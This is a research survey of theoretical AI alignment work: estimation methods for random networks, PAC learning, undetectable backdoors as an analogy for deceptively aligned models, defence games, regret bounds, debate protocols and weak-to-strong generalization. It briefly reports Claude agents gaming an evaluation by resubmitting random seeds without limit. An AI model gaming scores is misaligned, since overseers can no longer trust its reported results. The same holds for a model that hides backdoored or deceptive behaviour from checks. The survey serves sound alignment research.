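The algorithm, *cumulant propagation*, passes an approximate description of the input distribution through the network. The description consists of summary statistics called *cumulants*. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

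1. Begin with the inputs, which have mean 0 and variance 1 and are independent. All their other cumulants are zero.
2. At each weight matrix W, update the cumulants exactly. A mean vector μ becomes Wμ, a covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ, and the third-order cumulants are multiplied by three copies of W.
3. At each activation function, replace the function with a polynomial, work out the cumulants of the result and drop the least important terms.
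4. At the output, read off the means.

For the third step, Wu and colleagues use a *Hermite expansion*, which writes a function as a sum of the polynomials 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on. These are uncorrelated with one another when z is standard normal, and stopping the sum early gives the best polynomial approximation of that degree. For ReLU it begins

ReLU(z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1).

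The expansion also shows which terms the algorithm can drop. If two standard normal signals have correlation ρ, the covariance of their ReLU outputs is

0.25ρ + 0.080ρ² + 0.007ρ⁴ + …

Two different neurons in a network of width 256 typically have a correlation of about 1/16, so the terms after the second add only about a ten-millionth. But a neuron's correlation with itself is 1, so dropping those terms loses about 3% of its variance at any width. Wu and colleagues therefore handle repeated neurons separately, expanding powers of the activation function as well as the function itself. When they removed this refinement and a related one, the error no longer fell as the width grew.

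Accuracy depends on K, the highest order of cumulants that the algorithm tracks.

| K | What the highest order describes | Entries at width 256 | Squared error falls as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Means | 256 | 1/n |
| 2 | Pairs of neurons | 65,536 | 1/n² |
| 3 | Groups of three | 16.8 million | 1/n³ |
| 4 | Groups of four | 4.3 billion | 1/n⁴ |

The tables grow quickly, but Wu and colleagues can store those of third order and higher in a factorized form, which reduces the running time by a factor of about n.

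Sampling needs about 1/ε² inputs to reach a typical error of ε, and each input takes about n² operations per layer, so the total is of order n²/ε². The best version of cumulant propagation needs order n/ε² operations. With ε = 1/n, for example, sampling takes order n⁴ operations and cumulant propagation takes order n³. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, a fixed number of layers and an ε² that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n². Wu and colleagues expect it to extend to other activation functions. They conjecture that the squared error grows with depth L roughly as (L/n)^K.

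### Results at width 256

The experiments used ReLU networks and established the true averages from about 17 billion samples. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000. With four hidden layers the advantage was 10 to 100, and with eight the algorithm began to do worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method is often slower than sampling in actual running time because nobody has seriously optimized the code.

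To test their algorithm on rare events, Wu and colleagues changed the last activation function to output 1 if its input was above 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. They allowed roughly the computation needed for 5,695 samples. Sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability drops below about one in 5,695. Their algorithm had a relative error under 30% at probabilities a hundred times smaller, about one in 570,000, and it beat every alternative they tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than one in 5,695.

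This is a real improvement, but on an easy kind of rare event. The signals in a wide random network are close to Gaussian, so a method that starts from a Gaussian and corrects it should also describe the tails fairly well. But in Hilton's small trained transformers, a Gaussian fitted to the bulk of the outputs didn't capture the tails. A hidden trigger that training builds into a network could be even further from Gaussian.

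The estimates are also differentiable, so one can use them to train a network. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by lowering the estimated difference between the two, without running either network on examples. This worked, but ordinary SGD was slightly more efficient. They suggest the estimates may get worse as training makes the weights less random.

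### A contest that sampling has led so far

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to find better algorithms for random networks. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, but *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* said the organizers strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

In the first full phase, however, the best methods tended to be variations on sampling, as AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) acknowledges. That phase used networks of width 256 with 32 hidden layers, and the conjectured (L/n)^K scaling suggests why sampling did better. Going from 4 layers to 32 at the same width multiplies L/n by 8, which would multiply the expected squared error of a third-order method by 512.

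Two unofficial reports describe the difficulty in more detail. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026), a contestant's report with text written by Claude Opus 5, describes a method that tracks means, covariances and a substitute for the third-order cumulants that takes less computation. Tracking the third order in full would have taken at least 1.4 times the total computation allowed. With the same amount of arithmetic, a refined form of sampling had about a quarter of the method's error. But when Pepper supplied the true means and covariances at every layer, the method beat sampling by a factor of 4.7. So its main weakness was that its estimates of these quantities drifted from the true values through the layers.

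The other report, *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), is one participant's survey of published entries, written with help from a language model. Several of the strongest entries ran the network on carefully spaced inputs instead of random ones. In one team's comparison, random inputs gave 2.36 times the error of spaced inputs. The same team cut the error of third-order cumulant propagation by 77%, but it was still about eight times the error of the spaced inputs. Combining the two approaches worked best. The team used a cumulant-style estimate for the first nine layers to correct a sampled answer, which reduced the error of its sampling method by another 18%.

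For Phase 2, which closes on 17 October 2026, the organizers chose 16-layer networks of width 1,024, partly to make methods like the one from Wu and colleagues more competitive. The ratio of depth to width is now 1/64, the same as in the four-layer networks where that method had outperformed sampling. AIcrowd still expects the depth to cause problems.

The Phase 1 results are evidence against cumulant propagation for deep, narrow networks, which its guarantees never covered. Depth may be less of an obstacle in large language models. GPT-3 has 96 layers of width 12,288, a depth-to-width ratio of 1/128. The greater obstacle is that these models have been trained.

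### From random to trained networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts out as one, and the inductive step would update the estimator each time training updates the weights. ARC has no algorithm for that step and expects it to be much harder. Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the low-order cumulants matter most in them. But training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and there are far too many to track them all. The estimator would therefore need "advice", gathered during training, about which ones to track.

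This plan is based on a conjecture called the *matching sampling principle*. According to this conjecture, whenever we can estimate something by running a network on random inputs, a *mechanistic* method, which reasons from the network's structure, can do at least as well with the same amount of computation, if it is given suitable advice. Wu and colleagues call the conjecture bold. It would imply, for example, that we could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play.

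The evidence so far comes mostly from random problems, which need no advice. In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, mechanistic methods roughly match sampling at estimating the volume where random half-spaces overlap and the number of solutions to random logic formulas. They fall further behind on the permanents of random matrices, which are hard to compute. These successes show that the approach also works outside neural networks, but they can't show that useful advice exists for a trained model or that anyone could find it.

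One idea is to compress the trained weights into a short structured description plus randomness, and then apply the methods for random networks to the random part. ARC has found that if a network begins by scrambling its own weights with a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, a compact description of the weights may reveal little about what the network does next. ARC researchers have discussed wide networks trained under μP as a possible next case. These would be a less extreme test, because their features change during training but they still have the large width that the existing methods require.

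In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) describes what ARC hopes to do if the advice problem has a solution. Developers would monitor training for new structure, turn that structure into advice, estimate the probability of a catastrophe and train the model to lower the estimate. They wouldn't need an example of the catastrophic behaviour. ARC believes that good enough estimates could catch deceptive alignment during training, even in a model that behaves well on every training input.

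That would avoid the weakness Hubinger predicted in behavioural tests, that models would learn to spot them. But developers would need a formal definition of a catastrophe and a mathematical description of the inputs. Wu and colleagues use inputs that follow a normal distribution. A deployed language model's inputs come from people, websites and other programs, and Wu and colleagues leave open how to handle a distribution known only through examples.

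## Computational learning theory in formal alignment problems

ARC, whose estimation work needs a formal definition of a catastrophe, has also used *computational learning theory* to try to describe deceptive alignment formally. This branch of computer science studies which functions a machine can learn from examples and how much data and computation this takes. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with random labels showed that the field's standard bounds can't explain why neural networks generalize. Alignment researchers instead use the theory to prove what an overseer can and can't check.

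### Learning an interval

Suppose a hidden rule labels every number inside some interval "yes" and every number outside it "no". A learner sees random numbers with their labels and guesses the smallest interval that contains every "yes". This guess always lies inside the true interval, so it can be wrong only near the two ends. Its error can exceed 10% only if the examples missed a strip at one end that contains 5% of the probability. With 74 examples, the chance of missing either strip is at most 2 × 0.95^74, or about 4.5%.

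So 74 examples give an error of at most 10% with at least 95% confidence. This holds for every interval and every distribution of numbers, provided the test numbers come from the same distribution as the examples. Leslie Valiant introduced this kind of guarantee in 1984. It is called *PAC learning*, for "probably approximately correct".

A class of functions is learnable in this sense exactly when its *VC dimension* is finite. *Computable PAC learning* (Delle Rose, 2023) describes this theorem as fundamental to the field. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For intervals it is 2, because an interval can include both, either one alone, or neither of two points, but if it includes the outer two of three points, it must also include the middle one.

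PAC guarantees cover the worst case within a class of functions. They appeal to alignment researchers because current training methods are good at improving average performance but don't give good worst-case guarantees, as *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) points out.

The theory also distinguishes between having enough data and being able to learn from it *efficiently*, meaning in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Logical circuits of moderate size have a moderate VC dimension, so a moderate number of examples is enough to pick out a good one. But if a certain problem in number theory is as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can learn even shallow circuits.

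### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A *backdoor* makes a model behave differently on inputs with a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on its own data, but this won't reveal a backdoor that lets the company get any application approved by changing a few details.

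Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that such backdoors can be undetectable. Any classifier has a backdoored version, and no efficient test can tell the two apart by running them on chosen inputs. For some simpler learning methods, including one that trains networks with a single hidden layer, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who inspects the weights and the training data. The proofs don't rule out detection by someone with unlimited computing time, and the stronger result doesn't cover deep networks trained in the usual way.

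Goldwasser and colleagues were worried that dishonest contractors could plant backdoors in the models they train. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares these models to deceptively aligned ones, which would also behave well on nearly all inputs and badly on a few. The cue that leads a deceptively aligned model to defect would correspond to the backdoor's trigger. ARC concludes that, in the worst case, no efficient inspection of a model can determine whether it is deceptively aligned.

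However, developers may not need to settle that question. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that developers can neutralize some backdoors by averaging a model's answers over slightly altered copies of each input, if they know how much the trigger can change an input. ARC's researchers took up the idea of checking inputs as they arrive.

### A game between attacker and defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a game about functions that answer 0 or 1.

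1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

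The defender sees a complete description of the function and can draw further inputs. The order of the steps matters because an attacker who could choose the trigger would take two functions that differ on one rare input and use either one as the original. The defender would then have no way to tell the original function from the altered one.

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the best guaranteed chance of winning is about 1 − c·d·ε, where d is the VC dimension and c stays between two fixed constants. The defender therefore wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d. The chance never falls below one half, because the defender can always guess at random.

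Functions that answer "yes" only inside an interval show why. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.001, the attacker could start with an interval so tiny that the answer is almost always "no", then replace it with another tiny interval around the trigger. Neither interval is suspicious by itself, but the defender who receives the second one also receives an input inside it, which is suspicious because the function almost never answers "yes".

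The general strategy uses this by relearning the function. The defender labels 200 random inputs using the function under suspicion, then predicts the answer on the given input from those labels alone. More than 80% of the time, none of the 200 inputs falls where f and f* differ, so the labels reflect only the original function. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and raises the alarm if most predictions disagree with the function's answer on the given input. For intervals, this strategy provably wins at least about 97% of the time.

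The strategy fails for more flexible classes. If a class can label d inputs in every possible way, changing the answer on one of them produces another ordinary member of the class. The attacker can make such a change once ε reaches about 1/d.

Christiano and colleagues adapted the voting argument from a theorem by Hanneke and others about poisoned training data, and that theorem uses a 1994 result on prediction. Most of the new proof comes from the older ones, so this is a clear case of alignment work building on mainstream theory.

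### Defence with limited computation

The prediction method in that proof takes exponential time. But if a class is efficiently PAC learnable and ε is small enough, the defender can use the efficient learner instead, which makes the whole defence efficient.

However, a class of functions can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable. In a collection of random functions, any two will probably disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f* to choose. This makes defence trivial, but no efficient algorithm can learn the functions. Christiano and colleagues proved this in an idealized setting. They acknowledge that the example is contrived, and they had no natural example of such a class.

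Decision trees are a natural class for which defence is faster than learning. A *decision tree* checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. A uniformly random input reaches a given leaf at depth k with probability 2^(−k). If the trigger reaches a leaf at depth k in the original tree and depth k* in the backdoored one, the trees also disagree on every other input that reaches the same two leaves. These inputs make up at least 2^(−k−k*) of all inputs, and this fraction can't exceed ε, the limit on how often the two trees may disagree. With ε = 2^(−60), at least one of the depths must be 30 or more. If the original tree has 1,000 leaves, a random trigger goes that deep in it with probability below one in a million, so the trigger almost always goes that deep in the backdoored tree. The defender can therefore flag any input that goes at least 30 levels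 deep.

This defence runs the tree only once and involves no learning. Christiano and colleagues call it *mechanistic* because it checks how the tree reaches its answer. ARC also uses the word for its estimation methods. But similar checks may be hard to design for other classes. Thomas Read found a backdoored logical formula in which the trigger causes no unusual pattern at any single step.

Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which are roughly as expressive as neural networks, if two cryptographic assumptions hold. The first is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that programs can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can distinguish two scrambled programs with the same behaviour. Under these assumptions, a polynomial-time defender does only negligibly better than a coin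 toss, even if f and f* differ on a single input out of 2^n. A defender with unlimited time would win almost every such game, so the obstacle is purely computational.

### Where the analogy with deceptive alignment fails

The game resembles deceptive alignment in some ways, since a deceptively aligned model would defect on inputs that are rare in training and developers could monitor it while it runs. ARC also gives a reason to expect a small ε. For neural networks, the VC dimension is roughly comparable to the number of parameters, and larger models usually get more training data. A model that misbehaved on many more than one in d inputs would probably do so during training, and training would then correct it.

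The random trigger is much less realistic. The relearning defence works because a fresh sample will probably miss a randomly chosen trigger, but a deceptive model would choose when to defect by reasoning about its situation. The game also draws the trigger from the same distribution as every other input, whereas a deceptive model might wait for something that never occurs in training, such as the year 2032 in Hilton's example.

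The defence also assumes that relearning recovers the honest function. If ordinary training produced a deceptive model, training a copy on its answers could produce another. ARC accepts this objection and thinks its successful strategy exploits a flaw in the analogy. Nobody has a check that recognizes the reasoning "I am no longer in training", though such a check would be more likely to carry over.

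The hardness result doesn't transfer directly either, because training is unlikely to produce cryptographic scrambling. ARC is still concerned because trained networks are already hard to read without it. On the other hand, developers can watch the whole training process. In the hardness proof, a defender who knew the attacker's secret key could easily find the trigger, and a record of training might help in a similar way. Christiano and colleagues proposed studying games that give the defender such information, but the existing theorems don't cover them.

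None of these theorems assumes anything about how SGD works. They represent training only by analogy, as an attacker who can choose any function the rules allow. This makes the positive results very general within the game but leaves open whether the rules describe what training would do.

### Regret and irreversible mistakes

Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher, uses the same tradition to build a theory of agents. In an interview with Will Petillo, she said she doesn't focus on deep learning because nobody yet has a good mathematical theory of it. Her *learning-theoretic agenda* starts from statistical learning theory, computational learning theory and reinforcement learning theory. She hopes to add deep learning once others have explained it.

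The usual guarantee here is a *regret bound*. An agent's regret is the reward it could have earned by acting optimally from the start, minus the reward it did earn. If the average regret per step shrinks towards zero in every environment the agent considers possible, the agent learns to act well whichever one it is in.

Permanent mistakes make this impossible. Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons, and its first press is final. One button gives a reward of 1 a day forever, and the other gives nothing. If the agent presses the left button with probability p, it loses p a day on average when the left button is the bad one, and 1 − p when the right button is. At least one of these losses is a half or more, so in at least one of the two environments the regret grows in proportion to time.

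*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy's 2023 status report, calls irreversible transitions *traps*. Most earlier regret bounds assume either that there are no traps or that the agent starts over after each episode. Neither assumption suits alignment, where the worst mistakes are irreversible.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proved a regret bound without either assumption by letting the agent occasionally leave a decision to an advisor. In the button example, this helps only if the advisor knows which button is safe. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and an agent with finitely many hypotheses. The algorithm's settings depend on how far ahead the agent is meant to plan.

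Learning can be slow even without traps. An agent that must guess a 20-bit password without hints needs about half a million attempts on average, although the password contains only 20 bits of information. A general regret bound therefore can't depend only on how much the agent has to learn and how quickly it can move between states.

The true environment may also be missing from the agent's hypotheses, especially if it contains other agents as complicated as the agent itself. Kosoy's approach, *infra-Bayesianism*, allows hypotheses that specify a set of probability distributions. For example, a hypothesis might specify only that a slot machine pays out between 40% and 60% of the time, and the agent plans for the worst case in that range. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives upper and lower regret bounds for repeated choices of this kind. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision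 Making* (2025) extends an existing framework for decision making to sets of distributions.

This work builds on mainstream theory, and the *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* includes several standard papers on regret. But the guarantees apply only to algorithms designed to satisfy them, not to networks trained with SGD. Low regret also shows only that an agent is good at earning its reward, and that reward may not match what people want. Kosoy has sketched a way an AI could learn its user's values, but calls it hypothesized. In 2023 she wrote that most of the agenda's work was still to come.

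### Debate as an interactive proof

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems by having two of them debate in front of a human judge, so that the judge could settle questions that a person couldn't answer alone. They modelled this on *interactive proofs*, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover whose answers may be false.

Suppose a claim rests on an argument with a million steps. One debater splits the argument in half and vouches for both halves. The other picks the half that contains a mistake, and they repeat the process on that half. After about 20 rounds, the judge has only a single step to check. If the debaters have unlimited ability, a judge can use this method to settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

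A famous theorem gives a single prover the same power as debate. But *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that this theorem requires a precise mathematical description of the whole computation. In AI oversight, some steps require a person to answer questions that no formula can, such as whether a contract clause is fair. The debate theorem still holds if one treats human judgement as a black box.

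Debate also assumes that an honest debater can always find the faulty half of an argument, which real systems may not be able to do. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, but a quick test shows both debaters that it isn't. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. To find a range that does contain one, the honest debater would have to factor the number, which may be infeasible. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it has also arisen in experiments with debate.

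*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which the honest side needs little more computation than solving the problem requires. The number of human judgements stays fixed no matter how long a contract or argument is. However, the debaters must write out a complete argument that a human could check, instead of expanding only the disputed part.

### Prover-estimator debate

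*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the recursion but gives the second debater an easier job. A prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and an estimator assigns each a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim in the same way, until a human judges the final one. The prover gains only if it gets the direction right, and gains more the further off the estimate was.

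In the example of the large number, suppose the prover offers ten ranges, one of which contains a factor. The estimator gives each range a 10% chance of containing it. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will probably pick a range without one, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error is about 0.01, so the prover gains very little from obfuscation.

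Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for every prover there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover can't, on average, distinguish from the truth. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, by a factor that includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. That term is 64 for two subclaims but over a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only when each round has few subclaims.

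An honest prover needs protection too, because an estimator could defeat a good argument by lowering many probabilities slightly, so the proof requires *stability*. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug support it. The supporting studies remain a majority unless a quarter of them are wrong, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies. By contrast, a mathematical proof in which all q steps must be right has ρ = q. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. For five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates when ρ = 4 and 100,000 when ρ = 10.

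If the only arguments the prover can find are unstable, the protocol rejects them even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three theorists from Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin found and fixed the error, and are now coauthors.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions about training. The prover must know the right answers to its own subclaims, and training must get close to an equilibrium in which the estimator gives its best response to the prover's strategy. Given these conditions and stability, the prover answers nearly all training questions correctly. But the proof constructs the estimator using the true answers, which nobody has during training, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that gradient descent will find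 one. The result is also an average over the training questions, so it doesn't rule out a model that defects on very rare inputs, which is the case the backdoor game was meant to capture.

Chen and colleagues want to avoid relying on two evenly matched debaters, one of them truthful. An earlier result shows that no single-prover method can work for every computation that consults a human, because the outcome might depend on every human answer being right. They therefore consider computations whose outcome stays the same when a small fraction of the answers are wrong. If that fraction can be as high as 1%, the verifier needs to check only on the order of 100 answers.

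These protocols protect against false claims regardless of how developers trained the model. Some versions work against any prover, and others only against provers with realistic computing power. But someone must first describe the task as a fixed series of steps and human judgements that can tolerate some errors. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer, which would help with careless mistakes but not with mistakes that most people share.

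## Theory written in answer to alignment findings

Debate protocols are meant to help people judge work that they couldn't check alone. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI took a different approach to the same problem and asked how much a strong model can learn from a supervisor that is often wrong. The results surprised theorists, who have been trying to explain them mathematically ever since.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

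Developers usually align language models by rewarding answers that people rate highly, which works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when people can't, using a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they separately fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and spanned a ten-million-fold range of pretraining compute.

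They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, a student trained on the teacher's labels gets 75%, and the same student trained on correct labels gets 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
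| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text without labels |

Student models did better than their teachers in almost every setting. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, rewarding confidence raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The poor result on predicting human preferences matters most for alignment, because developers use such predictions to train assistants. Burns and colleagues concluded that the usual training methods would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

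The students also learned some of their teachers' mistakes. On the language benchmarks, stopping training when the students scored highest against the correct labels would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap. Yet larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to copy them.

In 2026, AI agents made much more progress on a smaller version of the problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine Claude agents then recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000 according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*.

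That figure should be treated with some caution, because the agents could submit answers for scoring without limit, and some exploited this by trying one random seed after another. When the researchers applied one of the best methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, within the noise.

### Bounding the student's error

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that, under certain assumptions,

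student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher.

The teacher's error, the student's error and the disagreement between student and teacher, called the *misfit*, are all average squared differences over the whole distribution of inputs. The student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit. For example, if the teacher's error is 0.25 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15.

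The proof uses a version of Pythagoras's theorem in which each function is a point and the squared distance between two points measures how much the functions differ. Training takes the student to the point closest to the teacher among those it can reach. If the lines from there to the teacher and to the truth met at less than 90°, the student could get closer to the teacher by moving slightly towards the truth, so it wouldn't be at the closest point. The angle is therefore at least 90°, and the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from student to teacher and from student to truth.

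This argument requires two assumptions. The first is *convexity*, meaning that if the student can represent two functions, it can also represent any weighted average of them. Without convexity, the student might not be able to move in a straight line towards the truth. Convexity holds if developers train only the last linear layer of a network, but generally not if they train all of it. The second assumption is *realizability*, meaning that the student can represent the truth exactly.

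Charikar and colleagues also proved a version of the bound that does not assume realizability. If the best function available to the student has an error of ε, the bound gains a term of order √ε. With ε = 0.01, this term is about 0.1, ignoring constants, which would cancel all of the guaranteed improvement in the example above. Another term accounts for the limited number of training examples.

In their experiments on artificial data, the improvement was almost exactly equal to the misfit. The match was looser when they predicted chemical properties of molecules. On one dataset, they trained the same student with eight different teachers, and the student's average error was always higher than the teacher's error minus the misfit. In the best case, the student's error was 1.07, while that difference was 0.90.

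The original theorem covers only squared error, but most tasks in the OpenAI experiments were classification. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended it to other measures of error. In the paper's tests on language and images, the improvement was consistently smaller than the misfit. The paper attributed much of the shortfall to the realizability assumption failing, since the strong models made errors even when trained on correct labels.

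### Students that could copy every mistake

If the student can represent its teacher's function exactly, the closest point is the teacher itself, so the misfit is zero and the theorem guarantees no improvement. A large language model can probably imitate a small one very closely, so the theorem doesn't fully explain why the largest students in the OpenAI experiments copied the fewest mistakes.

An example in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows how a student can fit its teacher's labels exactly and still predict better than the teacher on new examples. Suppose the correct answer y has variance 1, and the teacher sees only a noisy version of it. The teacher's best prediction is 0.6y plus noise with variance 0.24, so its error is 0.4² + 0.24 = 0.40. The student's representation contains y itself, along with a huge number of tiny, irrelevant features. When trained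 on the teacher's predictions, the student learns 0.6y and uses the irrelevant features to memorize the noise. Those features contribute almost nothing on new examples, so the student predicts about 0.6y there, and its error is about 0.4² = 0.16.

This is *benign overfitting*, which also causes the second descent in double descent. The bound of Charikar and colleagues gives the same answer if one measures the misfit on new examples, where it is 0.24, since 0.40 − 0.24 = 0.16. The misfit is close to zero on the training examples, so measuring it there would lead one to conclude wrongly that the student had gained nothing.

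In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2024) studied a student that can represent its teacher exactly and learns from teacher labels barely more accurate than random guesses. They proved that the student's accuracy approaches 100% with enough of these labels, but is no better than guessing with too few. In some cases, the same student would have failed completely if trained on the smaller set of correct labels used to train the teacher.

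This works because the one feature that determines the correct label stands out more in the student's representation than in the teacher's. Both models use the minimum-norm solution, which relies most on features that vary a lot, since these can fit the labels with small weights. The teacher's mistakes come from many features that each vary only a little, so the student needs far more data to learn those mistakes.

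Wu and Sahai took most of their method from existing work on linear models with Gaussian features, including their own earlier analysis of benign overfitting. They justify using a linear model with the neural tangent kernel, and Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models stay close to their linear approximation during fine-tuning. The Gaussian features are harder to justify, and Wu and Sahai adopt them to make the mathematics tractable.

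In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) studied a model somewhat closer to real networks: two-layer networks with a random first layer, where the student is simply wider than the teacher. For one family of target functions, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to a hundredth. Medvedev and colleagues had already shown that such a student can't do better than this. The improvement can shrink or disappear with other target functions or stopping times.

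In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) allow the student to learn features. Whether its overfitting is benign or harmful depends on a ratio that grows with the number of examples and the fourth power of a signal's strength. If the signal is half as strong, the student needs 16 times as many examples for its overfitting to stay benign.

### Little effect on practice so far

Charikar and colleagues suggest using their bound to choose among several possible teachers. A developer could train a student on each one and keep the student for which the teacher's error minus the misfit is lowest. On the molecular dataset described above, this rule picked the best of the eight students. But measuring a teacher's error requires correct labels, and a developer who has those can measure each student's error directly.

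The misfit alone is more promising because it doesn't require correct labels. In principle, it could show how much a student has improved on tasks where nobody can check the answers. But this works only if the student can represent the truth, or something very close to it, which is hard to confirm without checking some answers.

Some of the other advice repeats what experimenters had already found. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds for classification and recommends using accurate, well-calibrated teachers and not training students for too long. Burns and colleagues had already seen that training too long does harm, and they adapted their confidence method from older work on learning with few labels. Wen and colleagues describe five of their agents' methods without mentioning any weak-to-strong theorem, though some of the ideas may have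 come from theory papers.

The effect on theory is easier to see. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) cites four theory papers on the subject from the 2025 meetings of ICML and NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences. Charikar's team presents its work as a contribution to alignment, but its funding came from Simons Investigator awards, which aren't specific to AI safety. That makes the work a borderline case of mainstream theory by the definition used here.

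Better theorems may not be enough to change practice, because the successful examples depend on the student representing the truth more readily than its teacher's mistakes. This may not hold when the teacher is human. Burns and colleagues note that future models will probably have clear representations of human behaviour, so "what a person would say" could be as easy to learn as "what is true". A student could then reproduce human mistakes on new examples too, and its misfit would be close to zero. Burns and colleagues also warn that their students were pretrained on a great deal of human-level work, which may have made the students' abilities artificially easy to bring out.

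### Why networks add with waves

Theorists have had more complete success with a finding from mechanistic interpretability. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a network that had learned *modular addition*, the arithmetic of clocks. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. The network represented numbers as angles and added them by rotation. Each hour on the clock is 30°, so 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. Their sum is 420°, the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock.

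A network can do this with sines and cosines, known as *Fourier features*, because

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

It can then score each possible answer by the cosine of its angle from the sum. The correct answer, 2, scores 1, but 3 scores almost as high, at cos 30°, or 0.87. A second wave that turns five times as fast gives 2 a score of 1 and 3 a score of cos 150°, or −0.87. Adding the scores from the two waves gives 2 a total of 2 and 3 a total of 0.

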